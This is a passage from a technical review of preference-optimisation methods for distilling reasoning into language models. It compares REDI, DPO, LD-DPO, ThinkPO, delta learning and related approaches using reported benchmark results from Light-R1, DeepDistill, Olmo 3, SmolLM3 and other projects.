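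$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{|y^{+}|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{|y^{-}|}$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is SFT on the chosen answers, and with $\alpha=1$ both answers count equally. They settled on 0.8.

The simplification removes the weight that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to keep DPO's output from degenerating. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the REDI loss has no minimum, because the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit and the downward push on it never weakens. Training stops because the learning rate falls to zero over a single pass through the pairs.

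The lower weight on the rejected answer helps to prevent likelihood displacement. This is a particular risk here because R1 wrote both traces, so they probably share much of their wording. Suppose that in one step the loss term for the chosen answer would raise that answer's log-probability by 1.0, while the term for the rejected answer, at full weight, would lower it by 1.1. With $\alpha=1$ the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.1, and with $\alpha=0.8$ it rises by 0.12.

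Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same balance in a simple reinforcement-learning method. They weight each answer by $r-V$, its reward minus a baseline that the developer sets. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the weights are $1-V$ and $-V$. Setting $V=0$ gives SFT on the correct answers, and REDI's $\alpha$ of 0.8 corresponds to a $V$ of about 0.44.

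When the student writes the answers itself, giving more weight to the wrong ones can help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the reinforcement learning signal into a reward for correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones. Increasing the penalty's weight improved the student's chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

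The squeezing effect could explain why the best weight differs, since R1's wrong answers contain more tokens to which the student assigns low probability than the student's own wrong answers do. If so, this favours student-written rejected answers, though SFT on R1's traces narrows the difference by making the student more likely to use R1's wording.

### Stability against peak score

DPO, SimPO and the $\alpha=1$ version of the REDI loss often collapsed when the learning rate was badly tuned. The probability of both answers in each pair fell rapidly, and so did accuracy.

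Xu and colleagues studied this under DPO with three values of $\beta$. DPO's gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so they lowered the learning rate as they raised $\beta$, to keep the first steps about the same size.

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Peak MATH-500 score | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 80.9 | Collapsed |
| 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ | 80.3 | Stable |
| 0.1 | $10^{-8}$ | 78.3 | Stable |

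The best peak came with $\beta=0.001$, a hundred times smaller than the usual 0.1, possibly because the traces are long. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient on a pair of long traces weakens after a tiny shift in log-probability per token. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 allows a shift a hundred times larger, so a 10,000-token trace can shift as far per token as a 100-token chat reply can with $\beta=0.1$.

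However, the comparison may be uneven. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the loss by 100 hardly changes the steps, while cutting the learning rate to a hundredth makes them about a hundred times smaller. Xu and colleagues report similar step sizes at the start of training. But if they calculated these from the raw gradient, the run with $\beta=0.1$ trained much less than the others, which would explain its stability and its lower peak. They also tuned the learning rate separately for the two smaller values of $\beta$. They concluded that a larger $\beta$ makes training more stable but often limits the score.

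### What R1's failures added

The final scores are averages over five mathematics and science tests, with 16 answers per problem.

| Starting point | SFT only | DPO | SimPO | REDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of SFT | 41.9 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Five passes of SFT | 45.8 | – | – | 49.5 |

Starting from the three-pass model, DPO gained 5.3 points and REDI gained 6.4. Two more passes of SFT, which uses no rejected answers, would have produced most of that gain, at 3.9 points. The five-pass model is the better test because SFT alone had nearly stopped helping by then. REDI still added 3.7 points and raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.9 to 28.1. So the student very probably learned something from R1's failures that it would not have learned by copying more of R1's successes.

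It is less clear that the REDI loss is better than DPO. Its 1.1-point lead is unlikely to come from chance in sampling the answers, since each average has a standard error of about 0.3. But every preference score comes from the best checkpoint of a tuned run, and the researchers tuned on MATH-500, one of the five tests. REDI's lead could therefore come from luckier tuning rather than a better loss.

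DeepSeek's own distilled model of this size, trained on 800,000 private examples, averages 48.6 on the same tests. The REDI model scored slightly higher after training on 131,000 public examples.

### Students that find the teacher's answers unlikely

REDI's student had learned R1's style through SFT before it trained on any pairs. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) tested what happens without that step. Its pairs came from a teacher's reinforcement learning, during which the teacher attempted every problem 16 times and a verifier marked each attempt. Developers normally delete these attempts and spend more compute generating new solutions with the finished teacher.

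The first teacher is Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 competition problems, with solutions of at most 3,072 tokens. The table gives MATH-500 scores for five students. The two-stage recipe begins with SFT on the 519 problems that the teacher always solved, then applies DPO to pairs from problems it sometimes solved. For each problem, the recipe uses the correct and incorrect attempts to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, while the plain SFT and DPO runs pick attempts at random.

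| Student | Untrained | SFT on saved solutions | DPO on saved pairs | Two stages | SFT on new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 23.2 |

For three students, DPO on the saved pairs beat even SFT on newly generated solutions. It did badly for the other two, and barely changed Gemma's performance. With a second teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a different set of problems, DPO on random pairs beat SFT on saved solutions for only one of the five students.

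Tiwari and colleagues found that DPO fell behind SFT for the students that gave the chosen answers the lowest probability before training. Running SFT first raises that probability. With the same selected pairs, this step raised Gemma's score from 4.3 to 17.1 and changed the scores of the three stronger students by at most three points in either direction. The result for the top student, Qwen3-4B, calls for some caution because the teacher was developed from that model. The teacher's early attempts were close to what Qwen3-4B would have written itself, so this student's pairs were nearly on-policy.

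These results come from one training run per setting, and the researchers chose checkpoints by MATH-500 score. The pattern still agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on the chosen answers first.

### DeepDistill: the same kind of pairs at 32 billion parameters

*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* used R1-written pairs to train a much larger student, DeepDistill-32B, which had also learned from R1's traces. The researchers began with about 67,600 prompts in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and general reasoning. For each prompt they took R1's best answer as chosen and its worst as rejected, provided the worst had failed verification.

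They cleaned the mathematics problems extra carefully. They had R1 attempt each one four more times and dropped those it always or never solved. If R1's most common answer differed from the listed one, they got a third answer from an OpenAI model and discarded the problem if all three differed. This should remove many wrong listed answers, which were a problem for Light-R1.

The correct answers in these pairs were longer, with a median of 19,510 characters against 16,235 for the rejected answers. This difference affects training under DPO because each implicit reward sums the changes in log-probability over all of an answer's tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 12,000 tokens and the rejected one 8,000. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.001 per token widens the gap by 12, while lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount per token widens it by only 8. The longer answer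 therefore has more influence on training. If it is the chosen one, the student learns from thousands of extra places where the text continued instead of stopping.

The effect depends on how many tokens' probabilities can change during training. The paper attributes it to the lower total probability of long texts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both implicit rewards start at zero however long the answers are.

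Length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO) reduces the influence of the extra tokens. If $\ell$ is the length of the shorter answer in the pair, it replaces each answer's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le \ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\alpha\sum_{t>\ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to REDI's. At 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and at 0 it excludes everything past the length of the shorter answer. The researchers used 0.3, so the 12,000-token answer in the example would count as 9,200 tokens. As a side effect, the longer answer's last line, which determines whether the answer is correct, counts less.

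Training used $\beta=0.1$ and one pass through the data for both losses. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys checkable instructions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Arena-Hard has a model judge answers to difficult chat requests.

| Test | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
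| Arena-Hard | 78.9 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Average score | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Average length in tokens | 6,273 | 7,839 | 7,445 |

On AIME 2024, both gains are less than one problem out of 30, and the one-point difference between the two loss functions means little. DPO's gain of 2.7 points is almost the same as the 2.8 points Light-R1 gained from its student's own mistakes. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two projects had different students and DeepDistill used far more pairs, but it gives no sign that student-written mistakes help more on AIME.

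About 2 of the 3.3 points in LD-DPO's average gain come from Arena-Hard. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and LD-DPO's answers on that test were 28% longer than before. But DPO's answers were even longer and scored lower, so length alone can't explain the judge's scores.

The losses differ most on IFEval, where DPO's score fell 13 points and LD-DPO's rose almost 2. Wordiness, which the paper blames for DPO's drop, can't easily explain this 15-point gap, because DPO's answers on IFEval averaged only 4% more tokens than LD-DPO's (1,363 against 1,307). Both were more than 20% longer than the original student's, which averaged 1,073. The average may hide a minority of runaway DPO answers, or the extra influence of long traces under DPO may have damaged something other than length.

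### ThinkPO: long answers over short ones

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) lengthened the student's answers on purpose in *Thinking Preference Optimization* (ThinkPO). The chosen answer is a long R1 trace that the student has usually seen during SFT, and the rejected answer is a short solution by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary mathematics model. Both answers reached the same result in 8,080 of about 10,000 pairs, so most pairs trained the student to prefer R1's long style of reasoning rather than to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones.

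The main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on 17,000 R1 traces. Its average over five tests rose from 55.3 to 57.4, and its answers grew from 9,117 to 11,040 tokens. The 8.6% accuracy gain that Yang and colleagues report is the average of the relative gains on each test. AIME 2024 dominates that figure because its score rose from 20.0 to 26.7, a relative gain of a third that came from solving only two more problems.

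The results on other students were mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 87.4 to 91.2 on MATH-500 but fell from 56.7 to 43.3 on AIME, where it solved four fewer problems. Its average over the five tests fell by 1.3 points. A student that had been through SFT on short solutions gained about 1.5 points on average but still solved only one AIME problem, so training a student to prefer long answers does not replace first teaching it to write them.

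The ThinkPO results also give little support for pairing answers of very different lengths. Yang and colleagues trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B, another student of R1, on three sets of 1,000 pairs, whose answers differed in length by 621, 1,525 or 4,758 tokens on average. The set with the smallest difference gave the best average score, 58.2, against 55.2 and 55.7 for the other two. Almost all of that lead comes from AIME, as the averages over the other four tests are 66.0, 65.6 and 65.5.

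### Marco-o1 v2: short answers and a student that doesn't finish

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommended nearly the opposite: the longest correct traces for SFT and the shortest for DPO. They built traces step by step with two ordinary chat models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, rather than copying a reasoning model. A search over different continuations produced a tree with several correct and incorrect paths per problem. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote neither the chosen nor the rejected answers.

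After plain DPO, the student often repeated itself or raised one doubt after another until it reached its length limit without giving an answer. Yin and colleagues added remedies one at a time. The table shows scores on MATH-500 and on the English part of Multi-IF, a test of instruction following, along with the share of attempts that ended without an answer in the required format.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | MATH-500 | No answer | Multi-IF | No answer |
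|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 | 5.4% | 76.6 | 1.7% |
| DPO | 41.8 | 31.8% | 6.3 | 90.9% |
| Shortest correct paths | 28.0 | 46.4% | 44.7 | 44.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 48.6 | 15.0% | 66.4 | 15.6% |
| SFT term in the loss | 48.6 | 8.6% | 78.9 | 1.9% |
| Masking of shared openings | 51.0 | 5.8% | 77.2 | 1.9% |

Short paths helped a great deal with instructions but made mathematics worse. In a separate comparison of long, middle and short paths, Yin and colleagues found the reverse on MATH, where the share without an answer fell from 28.4% with long paths to 16.2% with short ones, but on AIME it rose from 51.7% to 60.0%. Even their own results therefore give only weak support for short paths in mathematics.

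Conservative DPO did more for mathematics. It assumes that each preference label is wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that happens at a margin of about 2.2, and beyond it training pushes the answers back together. Ordinary DPO has no such limit. The added SFT term, the same idea as in Pang and colleagues' loss, then removed most of the remaining unfinished answers.

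The last remedy, masking, removes from the loss the opening words that paths from the same tree often share. Its effect is puzzling because identical openings already cancel in DPO and in conservative DPO, which depends on the same margin. Masking can change the result only through the SFT term, if it applies there, and the 2.4-point difference on MATH-500 may be partly chance. Masking would make more sense under SimPO or REDI, where the openings would not fully cancel because those losses divide the two responses' log-probabilities by different lengths.

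All the remedies together brought the student back to about its post-SFT performance, except on AIME, where its score fell from 15.0 to 8.0. It ended 0.4 points lower on MATH-500, 0.2 points lower on GSM8K and slightly higher on instruction following.

### When longer answers help

ThinkPO and Marco-o1 v2 disagree more about whether DPO's effect on length is good than about what that effect is. In ThinkPO and DeepDistill, where the chosen answers were longer, the students' answers grew longer too. Whether that helps probably depends on how reliably the student finishes its answers. DeepDistill-32B was a strong student that had learned from complete R1 traces, and it could use another 2,000 tokens on an AIME problem to check its work. Marco-o1 v2's student failed to answer 30% of AIME problems before DPO, so encouraging it to write more was likely to leave more problems unanswered. ThinkPO's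 length figures would not fully show this kind of failure, because Yang and colleagues left repetitive and incomplete answers out of the averages.

The results also depend on the task. Plain DPO on long traces damaged instruction following in both DeepDistill and Marco-o1 v2, but AIME scores rose in DeepDistill and fell in Marco-o1 v2. Thousands of extra tokens can help a model solve a hard mathematics problem, but they rarely help it follow an instruction such as avoiding a certain word.

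A developer can also mistake an effect of length for an effect of correctness. ThinkPO's two-point gain came mostly from pairs with no difference in correctness, so when a recipe pairs long correct traces with shorter wrong ones, a similar gain might come from length alone. Light-R1 reduces this risk somewhat by mixing overlong and overly short failures. A stricter check would be to match the lengths of the two answers in each pair and measure how much of the gain remains.

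## Olmo 3 and SmolLM3: a strong model's answers against a weak model's

SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 Think, two open reasoning models released in 2025, were trained on preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected one instead of the student. Their developers didn't need to sample the student or run a verifier, because they relied on the larger model usually giving the better answer.

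### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

These pairs are based on an idea called delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even if the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes and copying it would not help.

They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through SFT but no preference training. The answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which is about as good as the student on GSM8K (75.7 against 76.0), and Llama 3.2 1B, which scores only 44.4. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give the student's scores after each kind of training:

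| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3 |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4 |
| DPO, 3B model's answers over 1B model's | 81.5 |

SFT on either set of answers made the student worse, but DPO on both sets raised its score to 5.8 points above the better of the two models that wrote the answers.

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment that replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. The student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, far more than in either answer, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and it hardly changed when both answers had three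 headings. These results support the hypothesis, but they also suggest that DPO could exaggerate a useless difference in the same way.

A third experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. Its average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and preference training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped lowered it to 63.2. The hypothesis predicts this order, but the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance.

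### Matching Tülu 3, and when the pairs fail

The full Tülu 3 recipe uses 271,000 prompts, answers from 22 models, and GPT-4o as a judge, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family.

| Preference data | MATH | GSM8K | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 76.0 | 57.2 |
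| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The best of the data sets that always prefer the larger model's answer worked as well for training as Tülu 3's own preference data. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with that rule for 80.5% of the data set's pairs, and relabelling the pairs with those judgements gave an average score of 62.9, which was no improvement.

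However, Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, is about as strong as the student only on average (57.5). It scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's score, so the improvement on MATH may come from a better teacher. The Llama result on GSM8K is clearer evidence, because there the better model was no stronger than the student.

To find out how large the gap must be, Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose with the rating gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which averages 11.4 points below the student, helped less than their rating gap would predict. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as strong as the student, using a stronger one made little difference.

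Two of the 21 data sets made the student worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 14B or 32B model, and the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training against them taught the student to avoid good answers.

### The theory for logistic regression

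Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a vector $\theta$ of $d$ weights and labels a point $x$ as 1 if $\langle\theta,x\rangle\ge 0$. The points follow a standard normal distribution, and a vector $\theta^*$ determines the true labels, so a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$.

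The student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. The loss is just the difference between the two log-probabilities, without DPO's reference model or its $\sigma$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The stronger teacher lies closer to $\theta^*$, so this difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ however weak both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine of each model's angle to $\theta^*$, and $e$ for the part of its unit vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Training helps at first if

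$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The right-hand side is large only when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. This is rare for teachers drawn at random in many dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The improvement can be tiny, though. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2% accuracy. Training for too long would eventually lower its accuracy to 57%, below both teachers, so training has to stop early. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the difference, so a correlation of 0.9 between their errors raises the best accuracy to 81.6%. This is a reason to take both answers from the same model family. The random-teacher assumption is doubtful for language models, which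 learn from much of the same text and probably share many errors with the student too.

### Olmo 3 Think's pairs

The Allen Institute for AI then used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the 7B model first went through two passes of SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning traces by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1.

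Only about a tenth of the preference set's 200,000 prompts are mathematics problems, and the rest cover chat, programming, science, safety and other tasks. Both Qwen models answered every prompt with reasoning switched on. The developers removed chosen answers that were off topic or revealed that they came from another developer's model, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because a faulty one might add useful contrast. They also removed prompts that overlapped with the test sets.

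Long traces made experiments expensive, so the Olmo 3 team first compared prompt mixtures using short answers without reasoning. They then generated traces for only the three best mixtures and kept the one that worked best. They trained with DPO for one pass over the data, and tried several learning rates and data set sizes because stopping early had proved important.

Earlier Allen Institute recipes used a judge to pick from many models' answers. Ettinger and colleagues did not do this for Olmo 3 Think because few available models had openly readable reasoning traces.

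### Further SFT against DPO on the same chosen answers

Light-R1's published results don't include a run trained only on the chosen answers. Ettinger and colleagues compared such a run with preference optimisation, using a development version of the 7B Olmo 3 model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
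| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Student after SFT | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the score on all ten tests. DPO on pairs that contained the same answers raised the average by 2.6 points and the two AIME scores by 4.7 and 7.5. With 32 attempts per problem, gains of that size are unlikely to be sampling noise. However, DPO lowered three scores, including IFEval's by 4.5 points.

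This is strong evidence that the rejected answers contributed something, because imitation alone can't explain the gain. It is less clear why imitation did so much harm, since Qwen3-32B beat the student on all ten tests, usually by a wide margin. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the student's earlier SFT data. The change of prompts may also have contributed, since mathematics made up nearly 40% of the SFT examples but only a tenth of the preference prompts. Another possible reason is the size of the updates. SFT usually runs at ten or twenty times DPO's learning rate, and if this run did too, it would have changed the student much more than DPO did.

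The final 7B model gained about 5 points on each AIME exam from preference training, compared with an average of about 1 point for Light-R1. The comparison is weak evidence about which kind of rejected answer is better, because Light-R1's student was a stronger 32B model and trained on only 3,000 pairs.

### The effect on later reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the 7B model, once with the preference stage and once without it.

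| Training stages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 73.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

DPO's 2.6-point advantage over SFT shrank only to 2.2 points after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised instruction-following performance above its level before the drop. These scores come from a single evaluation run, so small differences on individual tests mean little.

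DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model repeat solutions it already found often. This may be why the DPO model was a good starting point for this kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. A model that can solve more problems at least occasionally has more to learn from.

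### SmolLM3 and Instella-MoE

SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, had used the same two Qwen models some months earlier. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers paired the Qwen models' reasoning traces to train SmolLM3's reasoning mode, and used Tülu 3's preference data for its ordinary chat mode. They chose anchored preference optimisation (APO) as the loss because it was more stable than DPO and scored higher in their tests.

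Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* identifies the version of APO used for SmolLM3 as APO-zero, which raises the likelihood of the chosen answer. This fits the rule for using APO-zero, since Qwen3-32B is far stronger than a 3B student. But in the chat experiments of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, APO-zero lowered the student's score by 12 points when a strong teacher's answers were paired with the student's. SmolLM3 may have avoided a similar drop because its SFT data already contained traces by Qwen3-32B, and because its rejected answers came from the same model family as the chosen ones, so the answers in each pair probably differed less in style.

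In a test on precise instruction-following prompts, APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model. Olmo 3 Think's score on the same benchmark fell after preference training, but its training prompts covered many other tasks.

The best learning rates for the reasoning mode were about a tenth of the SFT rate or lower, and the developers settled on a twentieth. They tried $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that 0.1 worked best and that lower values left the model worse than before. A low $\beta$ lets the student move further from the reference model, so this result suggests that too much movement did harm. Hugging Face instead takes it as a reason to follow the preference data more closely, on the mistaken view that a low $\beta$ keeps the student near the reference model.

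Scores were fairly stable with 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, but performance in the reasoning mode dropped somewhat above 100,000. The final run used 169,000 pairs.

After preference training, SmolLM3 did worse on tests with very long inputs. Hugging Face traced the problem mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, but also noted that the preference examples were at most 24,000 tokens long. It averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result (weight 0.9) with an earlier checkpoint that handled long inputs well (weight 0.1). This restored the lost performance.

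Delta learning needed a further precaution in Instella-MoE, a 2026 mixture-of-experts model from AMD. Its router, a small component, sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised subnetworks, and training normally includes a load-balancing mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among them. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, switched this mechanism off during DPO to stop the routing from drifting. Drift would be a particular problem for DPO because it can change an answer's probability relative to the reference model for reasons unrelated to the preference. The final model averaged 73.2 on their tests, against 72.0 for Olmo 3 Think 7B, but that score also reflects reinforcement learning and a later distillation stage.

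### What reasoning pairs teach

Geng and colleagues had worked mainly with short answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on reasoning traces, using 16,500 mathematics problems and Nemotron-8B as the student. Pairs of answers from two small reasoning models, s1-7B and s1-3B, improved the student about as much as pairs of correct and wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Nobody had checked the small models' answers. SFT on s1-7B's answers alone made the student worse.

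They then kept s1-3B's answers as rejected and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. A judge rated how well each step in a trace followed from the last, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' ratings grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. As the gap widened, the student's scores in programming and science rose steadily, but its mathematics scores hardly changed. The mathematics result agrees with the plateau that Geng and colleagues found.

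Another test by Lee and colleagues raises doubts about what the student learned. They took both answers from Nemotron-4B and varied which were correct. The student's mathematics score was about 71.1 before training. It rose to 73.0 when correct answers were chosen over wrong ones, and to 71.9 when both answers were wrong. Even choosing wrong answers over correct ones raised the score. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer.

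But a wrong answer is unlikely to be preferable to a correct one because of better reasoning. Part of the gain could come from a more general effect of DPO. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO can concentrate probability on the tokens a model already ranks first. This makes the model's sampled answers less random, which may raise the average score whichever answer is labelled as chosen. The differences between the four settings are also small enough that some could be due to chance.

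Lee and colleagues found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked about as well as all 16,500. The most reliable method was to select pairs by how well the steps followed from each other. But SmolLM3 also did well with much smaller sets that nobody had selected this way, so 5,000 random pairs might have been enough.

### Shortcuts that identify the author

When one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the student can tell them apart by anything the two models do differently. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Guessing the chosen answer from that feature alone succeeds with probability

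$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the models use bold text in 90% and 30% of their answers, guessing from bold text which model wrote which answer is right 80% of the time, and more data from the same two models doesn't change this. The formula also applies to pairs of teacher and student answers. In the flawed version of Light-R1's data, the missing opening marker alone identified the rejected answer every time. When the student writes both answers, a feature is informative only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

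Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs. They also found that two Olmo 2 models wrote answers of about equal length, but a simple classifier could still tell the two models' answers apart fairly well by formatting alone.

They trained seven small models on preference data in which one large model wrote the chosen answers and one small model wrote the rejected ones, trying various combinations of the two. The results were much worse than those of Geng and colleagues. For one student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original preference data, which had answers from many models rated by a judge, raised the average score by 4.8 points. The data from one large and one small model lowered it by 0.1 points on average, although the student learned to tell chosen from rejected answers more accurately.

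Taking the answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four students tested. Gemma2-2B improved the most, with its gain rising from 0.8 points to 2.0. This supports the idea that the shortcuts were harmful, but the gains remained well below those from the judged data.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 5-point gain Geng and colleagues got from OLMo-2-7B-SFT with a single pairing. The two studies used different students and different models to write the answers, and Curci and colleagues divided each log-probability by the answer's length. They also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning, so their results are weak evidence against the reasoning pairs in Olmo 3 Think, where DPO clearly helped. But they show that a large quality gap does not guarantee a useful pair.

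Geng and Lambert describe side effects they saw while developing Olmo 3. Models would call themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The filter on the chosen answers is meant to prevent this, and leaving such names in the rejected answers should do little harm, because training makes those answers less likely. Models also did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert appear to attribute to a bias towards longer answers. Finally, starting DPO from a weaker SFT model could give a much better result than starting from the best one.

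### What the student's own mistakes would add

Qwen3-0.6B scores 15 on AIME 2025, and Olmo's student scored 59 before preference training, so many of Qwen3-0.6B's wrong answers probably contain mistakes the student no longer makes. The student's own wrong answers would show the mistakes it still makes. In ORPO-Distill, students gained far more when the rejected answers were their own mistakes rather than their teacher's.

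The logistic-regression model gives a further reason to use the student's own answers as rejected answers, but only when the chosen teacher is worth imitating. When the student replaces the weaker teacher $\theta_r$, the average update points from the student towards the chosen teacher, which amounts to imitation. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the chosen teacher 90%, with unrelated errors. Rejecting the student's own labels can raise its accuracy to 90.8%, while rejecting the labels of a 60% accurate teacher can raise it only to 81.5%.

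Olmo's student became worse when it imitated Qwen3-32B, so the same change, replacing Qwen3-0.6B's rejected answers with the student's own, might have made it worse. The two Qwen models share many habits, which largely cancel when their answers are paired. With the student's answers as the rejected ones, training would also push the student towards those habits. Keeping only the student's verified mistakes would partly counteract this, but only weakly on problems it rarely solves.

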